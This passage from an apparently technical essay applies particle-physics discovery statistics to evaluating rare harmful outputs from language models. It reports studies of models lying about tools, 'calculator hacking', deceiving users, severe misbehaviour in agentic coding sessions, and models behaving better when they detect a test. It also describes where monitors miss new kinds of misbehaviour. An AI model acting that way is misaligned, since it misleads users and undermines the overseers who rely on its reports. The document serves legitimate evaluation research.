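Macolino reports that when GERDA began taking data, its background was about 180 times the level that Caldwell and Kröninger had assumed in 2006. GERDA's physicists suspected that the detectors' electric fields were attracting radioactive potassium ions from the surrounding liquid argon, and enclosed the detectors in thin copper cylinders. An evaluator's forecast of the false-flag rate could be just as wrong.

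By the end of the experiment, the background was about half the level assumed in 2006. Agostini, Araujo and colleagues (2020), in *Final Results of GERDA on the Search for Neutrinoless Double-β Decay*, expected 0.3 background counts in the window around the line during the second phase. They found no signal and set a lower limit on the half-life of 1.8 × 10²⁶ years, about eight times the longer of the two claimed half-lives.

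They also calculated a Bayesian limit with a flat prior, 1.4 × 10²⁶ years, very close to the 1.35 × 10²⁶ that Caldwell and Kröninger had forecast from simulations. The agreement was partly luck, because the exposure was larger than planned and the background lower, but the overall efficiency was between 46% and 66% instead of about 75%.

The GERDA team called the second phase "background-free", although 0.3 expected background counts is far too many for a single count to be a discovery. With 0.3 expected false flags and the flat prior from the running example, one positive would leave the probability of H at 82%. It would take four positives to count as evidence and six to count as a discovery.

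GERDA's successor, LEGEND-200, took over its equipment. *First Results on the Search for Lepton Number Violating Neutrinoless Double Beta* (Acharya, Ackermann and colleagues, 2025) reports eleven counts across a wide energy range in LEGEND-200's first 61 kilogram-years of data, with no sign of a line. Combining these data with those from GERDA and a third germanium experiment, the Majorana Demonstrator, gave a p-value of 0.29 for background alone and a limit of 1.9 × 10²⁶ years. According to *The Quest for Neutrinoless Double Beta Decay* (2026), this is the strongest limit for germanium so far.

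The combined data had about twice GERDA's exposure, yet the limit barely improved. Typical data without a signal would have given a limit of 2.8 × 10²⁶ years. LEGEND-200's own limit was also only half the expected one, partly because of one count 1.3 standard deviations from the line. Its pulse shape was compatible with a kind of background that occurs near one of the detector's electrodes, but the count had passed all the cuts the physicists fixed in advance, and they kept it. Evaluators who read their positives will be tempted to explain away an awkward one, so they should write down what counts as a false flag before they start.

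### Several thresholds for the same count

Particle physicists use *p-values* more often than posterior probabilities. A p-value is the probability that background alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Physicists usually express it as a number of standard deviations, or sigma, of a normal distribution. The usual threshold for a discovery at particle colliders is five sigma, which corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. When two teams at CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, both had results of about five sigma.

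Agostini and colleagues' 2022 review of neutrinoless double beta decay gives a looser standard of three sigma, or a p-value of 0.0027. *First results from LEGEND-200 on the search for neutrinoless double beta decay* (Saleh, 2025) uses this standard to state the experiment's goal, a three-sigma discovery sensitivity beyond 10²⁷ years. Alduino and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.0027 for CUORE and called it three sigma, but theirs is a posterior probability, not a p-value.

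In the running example, with a known false-flag rate, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Positives needed | Posterior probability of H at that count |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma p-value (0.0027) | 8 | 1.7% |
| Caldwell and Kröninger, evidence (posterior 0.01) | 9 | 0.38% |
| CUORE (posterior 0.0027) | 10 | 0.077% |
| Caldwell and Kröninger, discovery (posterior 0.0001) | 12 | 0.0023% |
| Five-sigma p-value | 13 | 0.0004% |

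The strictest p-value is hundreds of times smaller than the strictest posterior threshold, but it requires only one more positive.

Agostini and colleagues argue that their field can accept three sigma because physicists know in advance where the line must be, and because their systematic errors are easier to control than those at a collider. The first reason also applies to an evaluator who tests for one behaviour named in advance. The second is harder to claim when a new set of prompts can change the judge's false-flag rate.

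The review also says that Bayesian definitions of discovery sensitivity, including Caldwell and Kröninger's, are uncommon in the field. Frequentist methods have long dominated the field. Most experiments now publish Bayesian results as well, but without a strong signal these still depend heavily on the prior. GERDA's final Bayesian limit, for example, rises from 1.4 to 2.3 × 10²⁶ years if the prior treats all neutrino masses, rather than all decay rates, as equally likely. Caldwell co-wrote the GERDA paper, but it gives no posterior probability for H.

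### When a p-value and a posterior disagree

In large runs, a p-value and a posterior can support opposite conclusions. This is called the *Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, after the statisticians Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley.

Cousins explains it with the formula behind the penalty for a wide prior. If a normally distributed measurement is z standard errors away from zero, then

odds on H ∝ (width of the prior / standard error) × e^(−z²/2)

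The p-value depends only on z, but as the data increase, the standard error shrinks while the prior keeps its width, so the same z gives higher odds on H. The next table shows this effect for larger versions of the running example. In each version, the false-flag rate is known exactly and the prior for the harm rate is flat up to 1 in 400.

| Rollouts | Expected false flags | Positives | p-value | Posterior probability of H |
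|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 8 | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 241 | 0.27% | 50% |
| 100,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,395 | 0.27% | 92% |

With a million rollouts, 241 positives would meet the three-sigma standard but leave the evaluator with the same even odds they started with. The prior allowed for up to 2,000 extra positives, so an excess of only 41 is as unlikely under H as under not-H.

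Statisticians disagree about what to conclude from the paradox. Cousins quotes José Bernardo, who considers it a very serious problem for Bayes factors and uses a different method. Cousins stresses that particle physicists often do believe an effect is zero, or so close to zero that no experiment could detect the difference. A Bayes factor that can favour exactly zero therefore makes sense for them.

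A harm rate of exactly zero makes less sense for a language model, which may have some tiny probability of producing almost any text. An evaluator can still use H as an approximation for a harm rate too low to detect. In fundamental physics, as Cousins notes, no effect is too small to matter, because even a very rare decay could reveal a new force. For an evaluator, however, a harm rate of one in a trillion may not matter, while an excess of 41 per million could mean thousands of harmful replies a day. The estimated harm rate is therefore more useful to an evaluator than the probability that the rate is exactly zero.

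### Looking in many places

The five-sigma standard comes from searches in which physicists didn't know where to look. In the 1960s, they searched large numbers of histograms for bumps that might be new particles. With enough places to look, chance alone will produce an impressive bump somewhere. Physicists now call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. Many of the bumps disappeared when others repeated the experiments. Cousins traces the standard to a 1968 review by Arthur Rosenfeld, who advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma.

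The strict five-sigma standard roughly allowed for the many places where physicists looked for a signal, and also gave some protection against mistakes in modelling the detector. Cousins says that many physicists no longer know this history, and that some apply five sigma even after correcting for the number of places.

An evaluator who screens many behaviours has the same problem. Suppose the evaluator tests a harmless model for 50 behaviours, with 10,000 rollouts and 2 expected false positives for each. A conventional 5% test requires six positives, and at least one behaviour would reach that number in 57% of such evaluations. At least one would reach the evidence threshold of nine positives in 1.2%.

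Caldwell and Kröninger handle the effect through the prior. If a line could be anywhere in a range of width Δ, the prior for its position spreads over the whole range. Only positions close to the observed bump fit the data, so averaging over the prior multiplies the Bayes factor by roughly σ/Δ, where σ is the width of the line. This already makes the data weaker evidence for a line when its position was unknown, so the analysis needs no separate correction.

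Suppose the evaluator gives even odds to a completely harmless model and a model with exactly one of the 50 behaviours, with each behaviour equally likely. The Bayes factor for a signal is then the average of the 50 behaviours' Bayes factors. If only one behaviour has many positives, the other 49 add almost nothing to the average, so its own Bayes factor must be about 50 times larger than before. This raises the evidence threshold from nine positives to eleven and the discovery threshold from twelve to fourteen. The harm rate that the evaluation has an even chance of discovering rises only from 1 in 830 to about 1 in 690.

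The evaluator could instead give each behaviour its own even odds, independently of the rest. The thresholds would then stay at nine and twelve however many behaviours were on the list. But this prior implies that the chance of a model having none of the 50 behaviours is less than one in a thousand trillion, which few evaluators would believe.

These calculations include only the behaviours that the evaluator planned to test. Trying several judges, cut-offs or sets of prompts and reporting the most striking result also creates a look-elsewhere effect, which is harder to correct because evaluators often don't record how many combinations they tried.

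### The cost of a missed danger

All these conventions protect against false discoveries. They suit physicists, who lose little by waiting another ten years for better data. An evaluator often has a deadline for advising whether to release a model, and waiting for twelve positives could mean that a dangerous model is released.

A simple calculation takes both kinds of mistake into account. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the data. Acting on the danger, for example by delaying release, costs 1 unit if the model is harmless. Failing to act costs L units if the model is dangerous. The expected cost of acting is 1 − p and the expected cost of not acting is p × L, so the evaluator should act when

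p × L > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + L)

If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should act when the probability of danger exceeds about 1%. The discovery threshold requires a probability of at least 99.99%. Using it to decide whether to act would mean treating a false alarm as 9,999 times as bad as a missed danger.

The next table shows how large L must be to justify acting in the running example, if "dangerous" means that H is false.

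| Positives | Probability of danger | Act if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 1 | 7.0% | 13 |
| 3 | 19% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.73 |
| 9 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

With L at 100, the evaluator should act even if the judge flags nothing. This is largely because the evaluator started with even odds, and finding zero positives reduces the odds of a signal relative to H by a factor of only 20. If the prior probability of danger were below about 17%, zero positives would be enough to justify releasing the model. With a prior of 1%, it would take five positives to justify acting.

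The rule also assigns the same loss to missing any dangerous model, whatever its harm rate. If the judge flags nothing, any remaining signal is probably small, with an average of 1 expected true positive compared with 10 before the run. Suppose the loss from missing a danger is instead proportional to the harm rate and equals 100 for a signal of 10. With even prior odds, zero positives would then no longer justify acting. With one positive, acting and not acting would have equal expected losses, and two positives would be enough to justify acting.

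Cousins cites statistics textbooks that recommend choosing significance levels based on the consequences of both kinds of error and how strongly one believed the hypothesis beforehand. He says particle physicists consider these things informally but don't visibly use formal decision theory.

### The case for a strict threshold

A low threshold produces many false alarms. If evaluators acted on two positives, they would delay 59% of harmless models in the running example. At five positives, they would still delay 5%, and far more if they tested each model for dozens of behaviours. Developers who keep seeing false alarms will start to ignore real ones too. The loss from a false alarm therefore isn't fixed at 1 unit, because each one also makes later warnings less effective.

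A low threshold can also make the evaluation pointless, because an evaluator who would delay release even after zero positives doesn't need to run 10,000 rollouts to decide. Public claims are also hard to take back. Part of one collaboration made the Heidelberg–Moscow claim, and physicists needed about twelve years and a new experiment to refute it.

But these are mainly arguments against announcing a danger or delaying a release on weak evidence. An evaluator can respond to weak evidence in less drastic ways. Even Rosenfeld told experimenters to go ahead and publish small bumps, but to realise that a bump below about five sigma "calls only for a repeat of the experiment".

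An evaluator could likewise use a low threshold for collecting more data and a high one for claiming a discovery. Five positives, for example, leave the probability of H at 42%, which is far too high to claim a discovery but low enough to justify another 10,000 rollouts. Five more positives in the second run would lower it to 18%, while two more, the number expected from false flags alone, would raise it to 72%. If a false alarm that leads only to another run costs much less than one that delays a release, the same rule justifies the extra run at a much lower probability of danger.

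## How often language models produce rare harmful outputs

The number of rollouts an evaluator needs depends on the harm rate they want to detect. In the running example, 10,000 rollouts give an even chance of discovering a harm rate of 1 in 830, but the same chance of discovering a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 920,000 rollouts. Researchers have measured how often real models misbehave on test prompts and in everyday use, and their results show which of these rates are realistic.

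### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues gave their 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's safety training). For each request, they collected the 10,000 random answers and one answer generated by choosing the most probable next word at every step.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
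|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling more answers also changed which model seemed safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request.

A request counts in the last column if at least one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so the column doesn't show how often answers are harmful. A request with a true rate of 1 harmful answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of counting, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 10% chance.

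The low figure for Olmo-3-7B also limits how often the judge can have wrongly flagged that model. If false flags were spread evenly across all requests, a false-flag rate above about 1 in 50,000 would alone have raised the figure above 17.9%.

### Sampling from a more harmful model

Sampling ten thousand answers to each request takes more than 3 million answers per model. To reduce that number, Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sampled from a second model that resembles the one being tested but produces harmful outputs much more often, then corrected for the difference between the two models.

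Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the harm-prone model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge flags x and 0 otherwise. After k samples from the harm-prone model, the estimated rate is

rate ≈ (1/k) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Each answer's weight is the ratio p/q. Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the harm-prone model once in 10, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from the harm-prone model. Then 500 samples from the harm-prone model would contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. Their weights would add up to about 0.05, so the estimated rate would be 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of 13% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 500,000 answers to be as precise.

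In practice, the weights differ greatly between answers, so a few large ones can dominate the average and the reduction in samples is smaller. Angell and colleagues roughly matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples with 500 to 1,000 from the harm-prone model, which is 10 to 20 times fewer. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts in reply to harmless questions. Importance sampling helped more with flattery, the rarer fault.

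The comparison is least convincing for the rarest harms. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer on average, so they are a poor standard. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found nothing harmful. For requests with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, excluding them raises the average estimate from ordinary sampling to 1.6 in 10,000.

The estimator is correct on average, but a single run can be badly wrong. If the tested model gives a kind of harmful answer that the harm-prone model rarely gives, most runs will miss it and their estimates will be too low. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the tested model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. They tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. In a longer conversation, the ratios for each turn multiply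 together, so the importance weights would probably vary even more.

Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's errors either. The formula estimates how often the judge would flag the tested model's answers. In the running example, it would converge to 2.8 per 10,000, of which only 0.8 are harmful. The thresholds of nine and twelve positives don't apply, because a weighted sum doesn't follow a Poisson distribution. But the method gives human readers many more harmful answers to check, and they could remove the false flags before averaging.

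### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of 1 in a million has a tiny absolute error but is ten times too low. Scores based on logarithms take this into account, but they give an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, which is what ordinary sampling usually produces for very rare events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. If r is the true probability and s the estimate, then

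penalty = r^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = r to t = s

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when s is zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. With α at 1.5, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both receive a penalty of about 3.0. With α at 2, the penalty is 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one. The true probability always gets the best score, so the asymmetry affects only the ranking of imperfect estimates.

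Tests of the score used tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a random input making a particular word fragment the most probable next one. Its true probability, measured with over 4 billion inputs, was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in that many inputs.

The ranking of methods depended on α. With α at 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's new method came first on two of the models and tied on the third. With α at 2, an older method won because it tended to overestimate. Methods that searched for inputs triggering the event often found none and gave an estimate of zero. An evaluator who loses far more from a missed danger than from a false alarm may therefore prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate. The outputs tested were single word fragments from toy models, so the ranking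 may not hold for harmful answers from large ones.

### Rates that differ between prompts

The running example has a single harm rate, but the rate for one prompt can be thousands of times higher than for another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without adding any jailbreak. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's harm rate at about 1 in a million, but it was 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

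Choosing the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, because some estimates will be too high by luck. But the differences were also large in direct sampling. With 100 answers sampled for each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

The Poisson model still holds despite such differences if every rollout uses a new prompt drawn at random, because each rollout then has the same overall chance of being harmful. The model becomes unreliable when the evaluator samples each prompt many times or writes many versions of a few templates, because rollouts from the same prompt or template tend to be harmful or harmless together.

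Statisticians measure this tendency with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ. For repeated answers to the same prompt,

ρ = variance of the harm rate between prompts / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the average harm rate. It is 0 if all prompts have the same rate, and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. With m answers per prompt, the variance of the total is larger than for independent rollouts by a factor called the *design effect*:

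design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that even modest clustering reduces the information a set of prompts provides. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are about as informative as 290 independent ones.

For rare harms, even a ρ that looks negligible can matter. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random and samples each 100 times, and the average harm rate is 1 in 10,000. In every row of this table, the expected number of harmful outputs is one, but the chance of seeing any depends on how the harm is spread across prompts.

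| How the harm is spread | ρ | Design effect | Chance of at least one harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a rate of 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 prompt in 100 has a rate of 1 in 100, the rest zero | 0.01 | 2.0 | 47% |
| 1 prompt in 1,000 has a rate of 1 in 10, the rest zero | 0.1 | 10.9 | 10% |

With 10,000 different prompts sampled once each, the chance would be 63% in all three cases. An evaluator who wants to know the average rate should therefore use as many different prompts as possible. Sampling each prompt many times, as Angell and colleagues did, is better for finding which prompts can produce harmful outputs.

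Clustering isn't a problem if the evaluator cares only about the 100 prompts in the test, because the total for a fixed list of prompts with low rates is still close to Poisson. The extra variation appears when those prompts are used to represent other prompts. False flags can cluster in the same way. A design effect of 2 doubles their variance, which raises the discovery threshold from twelve positives to twenty-two, as in the earlier example.

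### The beta-binomial model

Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives an effective sample size, but Kaur calls this only a first approximation. A better method is the *beta-binomial* model, which gives each prompt its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The probability of k harmful outputs in m answers to one prompt is

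P(k) = [m! / (k! (m − k)!)] × β(a + k, b + m − k) / β(a, b)

where β is the beta function.

For rare harms, the effective sample size and the beta-binomial model can give very different results. With a ρ of 0.1 and 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, the effective sample size is about 920 rollouts, which gives a 9% chance of seeing a harmful output if the average rate is 1 in 10,000. The beta-binomial model gives 20%, because it also includes prompts with rates well below 1 in 10, which together raise the chance of seeing a harmful output. The evaluator therefore needs some idea of how the rates are distributed, as well as ρ.

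### Prompts or responses

Clustering also makes it important to say what a count refers to. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early version of Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that in four cases the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal.

The rate per prompt is 4 in 328, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response.

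Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more for deployment. According to the card, the model misbehaved in about half of its responses in one of the four cases, so the responses were not independent. Kaur recommends that developers state the unit they counted and either ρ or the effective sample size.

An evaluator who applies a discovery threshold to the number of prompts with at least one positive must also calculate the background per prompt. With five responses per prompt and a false-flag rate of 2 in 10,000 per response, about 1 harmless prompt in 1,000 would count as a positive.

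### Sending more samples to uncertain prompts

Sampling the same number of answers to every prompt wastes many answers on prompts where the model's behaviour is already clear. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) decide after each answer which prompt to sample next. They start with a beta prior for the rate at which each prompt produces the behaviour being tested. If the prior has parameters a and b, and r of n answers show the behaviour, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + r and b + n − r.

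The goal is to count the prompts whose rate of harmful outputs exceeds a cut-off. If γ is the posterior probability that a prompt's rate is below the cut-off, that prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count, which is largest when γ is one half. The next sample goes to the prompt where one more answer should most reduce the variance of the count.

The method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than sampling every prompt equally on two tests of AI agents, and less than half as many on a test comparing two chatbots. On JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful prompts, it saved almost no answers when the aim was to count prompts that the model refused more than 95% of the time. The model nearly always refused most of the prompts, but confirming a rate above 95% took many answers per prompt. With a cut-off of 80% or lower, the method needed 54% to 84% fewer answers.

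Rare harms are more like the 95% case. With a flat prior, an evaluator needs about 3,000 harmless answers to one prompt to be 95% sure that the prompt's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. If nearly all prompts are harmless, nearly all of them need that many answers, so the evaluator can save few answers overall.

Adaptive sampling gives more samples to prompts with uncertain results, so the share of positives in the whole run no longer estimates the average harm rate. The posterior for each prompt remains valid, but the evaluator has to estimate each prompt's rate first and then average the estimates. The expected number of false flags also depends on how the samples are distributed across prompts, since the judge may be worse on some prompts than on others.

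### Extrapolating to more queries

The worst prompts in a small test are usually milder than the worst prompts that users will send. Jones and colleagues try to predict how much milder, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each query they measure the *elicitation probability*, the probability that a random answer shows the behaviour. They convert this probability, p, to a score:

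ψ = −ln(−ln p)

At high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ should fall roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to higher scores. The worst of n queries should then score near the value of ψ where the line gives a share of 1/n.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same fraction, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose p is 1 in a million at the top 1% of queries and 1 in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Another tenfold increase cuts it by a third again, to 2.7, so p is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries. For the worst of 100,000, −log₁₀ p is 1.8 and p is about 1 in 60.

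Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

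Most of these tests measured the model's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence. This method uses no judge, so it can't produce false flags, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates of the worst query's probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

A line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test. The method also assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated beyond a factor of 1,000, which is far less than the gap between a test and real use.

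Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast from their reworded requests. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a harm rate of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. With F estimated from 30% of the rewordings, the formula predicted the other 70% well. But a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both sets, which makes the test easier. Without a fitted line, the formula also gives zero probability to a query worse than any already seen, because F(τ) reaches 1 at the highest harm rate observed.

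### Forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested a new model on de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, so they didn't have to guess what users would ask. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

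These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

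In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, the largest error among the 20 forecasts. Most were accurate to within a factor of two to five.

Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in thirteen cases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in twelve of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests, which are built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Those tests are also a poor guide to how common misbehaviour is, because GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, over 300 times the rate in real use.

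But simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, so the assumption was hard to improve on.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The rates still differed from those in real use, so most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Rates also changed while a model was in use, often more from week to week than from one model to the next.

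OpenAI registered its forecasts publicly before GPT-5.4's release. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, still without looking at the results. The table shows these later forecasts, which were not always better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) forecast that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The later forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, further from the 63.4 in real use. After seeing the results, the team corrected two mistakes in the figures they compared their forecasts with, so they don't treat the final comparison with difficult prompts as confirmatory.

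The same grader produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so its false flags would appear in both. Agreement between them therefore supports the simulation but is little evidence that the grader is accurate. The judge in the running example would produce 20 false flags per 100,000 replies, more than the total rate in ten of the 20 categories. OpenAI's graders must produce fewer than that in those ten categories, but this doesn't establish how many of their flags are correct.

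### New kinds of misbehaviour

A list of 20 categories can miss a new problem, so Williams and colleagues also ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed the search would always notice a problem that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies from real GPT-5.4 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. To meet that limit, a problem must be common enough to occur 20 times on average in that many replies, a rate of about 1 in 35,000.

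The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4. When researchers applied it to a simulated release of the earlier GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in that series. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so finding it is limited evidence that the search would always notice a rarer problem.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. A detector classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. Conventional evaluations would underestimate the rate of harmful outputs from a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

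The simulation covers only one reply at a time and leaves out business customers and conversations with file attachments. It can't show how a new feature will change what people ask. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards. This applies the idea behind importance sampling to prompts instead of answers.

### Severe misbehaviour inside OpenAI

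The most serious misbehaviour may come from agents that can change files and run programs. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI repeated the simulation with its employees' coding sessions. A second model imitated the responses of outside tools so the new model couldn't do real damage. A monitor then rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

The monitor gave a severity of 3 to 0.01% of sessions for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and never gave a 4. In the running example, a harm rate of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, is almost never discovered. The card doesn't state how many sessions received a 3. Williams and colleagues describe a similar test with about 120,000 sessions, in which a rate of 0.01% would mean 12 positives.

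The monitor can also miss cases. It flagged the session in 97.6% of repeated checks on 21 real sessions that people had rated severity 3, and in 69% of checks on 63 borderline sessions. To test the monitor on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the description of each known kind from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read sessions that the monitor rates 3 or 4, so they could miss more than half of the severe cases of a new kind.

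### Which rates to simulate

The 20 rates for GPT-5.4 in real use range from 1 in 310 to about 1 in 45,000. Five are above 1 in 1,000, ten are between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and five are below 1 in 10,000. The running example's flat prior doesn't match this spread, because it puts 60% of its weight above 1 in 1,000. The prior that gives equal weight to each factor of ten is more realistic. However, the 20 categories are problems OpenAI already knew about, and unknown or more severe ones may be rarer.

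If the measured rates were the true ones, a judge with a known false-flag rate of 2 in 10,000 and a detection rate of 80% would have at least an even chance of discovering these numbers of them:

| Rollouts per category | Rate with an even chance of discovery | Categories at least this common |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 830 | 4 of 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,100 | 9 of 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,400 | 15 of 20 |

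A sensitivity study should cover average rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 for ordinary misbehaviour on realistic prompts. For severe misbehaviour, 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable upper end, since the monitor found severity 3 about that often and severity 4 less often. Discovering a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 98 million rollouts with this judge, so the study should also include better judges and prompts more likely to cause the behaviour.

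If the evaluation will sample prompts repeatedly, each simulated run should first draw a separate rate for every prompt, from a distribution as wide as the one Angell and colleagues found. Using the average rate for every prompt would overstate the chance of seeing a harmful output, by a factor of six in the most clustered example above.

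## How often judges flag harmless outputs

The judge in the running example wrongly flags 2 in 10,000 harmless rollouts. Some judges in the studies below wrongly flag harmless transcripts much more often. Developers tested the others on too few harmless transcripts to tell whether they do too.

### A monitor for deception

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives enough figures to estimate a monitor's false-flag rate on realistic conversations. The monitor checked the written reasoning of gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, for signs that the model was deceiving the user. It flagged about 2.1% of responses. On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (its *precision*) and that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses.

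If both figures also hold for the realistic conversations, the false-flag rate follows in three steps:

- False flags make up 19% of 2.1%, or 0.40% of all responses.
- Correct flags make up 1.70% of all responses. The monitor catches only 84% of deception, so the true rate of deception is 1.70% / 0.84, or 2.03%.
- The other 97.97% of responses are honest, so the false-flag rate is 0.40 / 97.97, or 0.41%. That is about 1 in 250.

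A monitor like this works well for a behaviour that occurs in 2% of responses, but if the behaviour occurs once in 10,000, only about 2% of the monitor's flags would be correct. On average, 10,000 rollouts would produce 41 false flags and less than one correct flag. Even if the evaluator knew the false-flag rate exactly, they would need about 15 million rollouts for an even chance of discovery, compared with 920,000 in the running example.

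The weakest assumption is that precision is the same on realistic conversations as on the internal dataset, because precision depends on how common deception is in the data. If more than about 10% of the internal conversations were deceptive, 81% precision would imply a false-flag rate above 2.1% on them. The rate on realistic conversations must be lower than that, since the monitor flagged only 2.1% of them in total. The monitor flagged 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3. If its precision was 81% for both models, its false-flag rate was more than twice as high for o3. The figures also combine minor and serious deception, and a monitor for one serious kind might make fewer mistakes.

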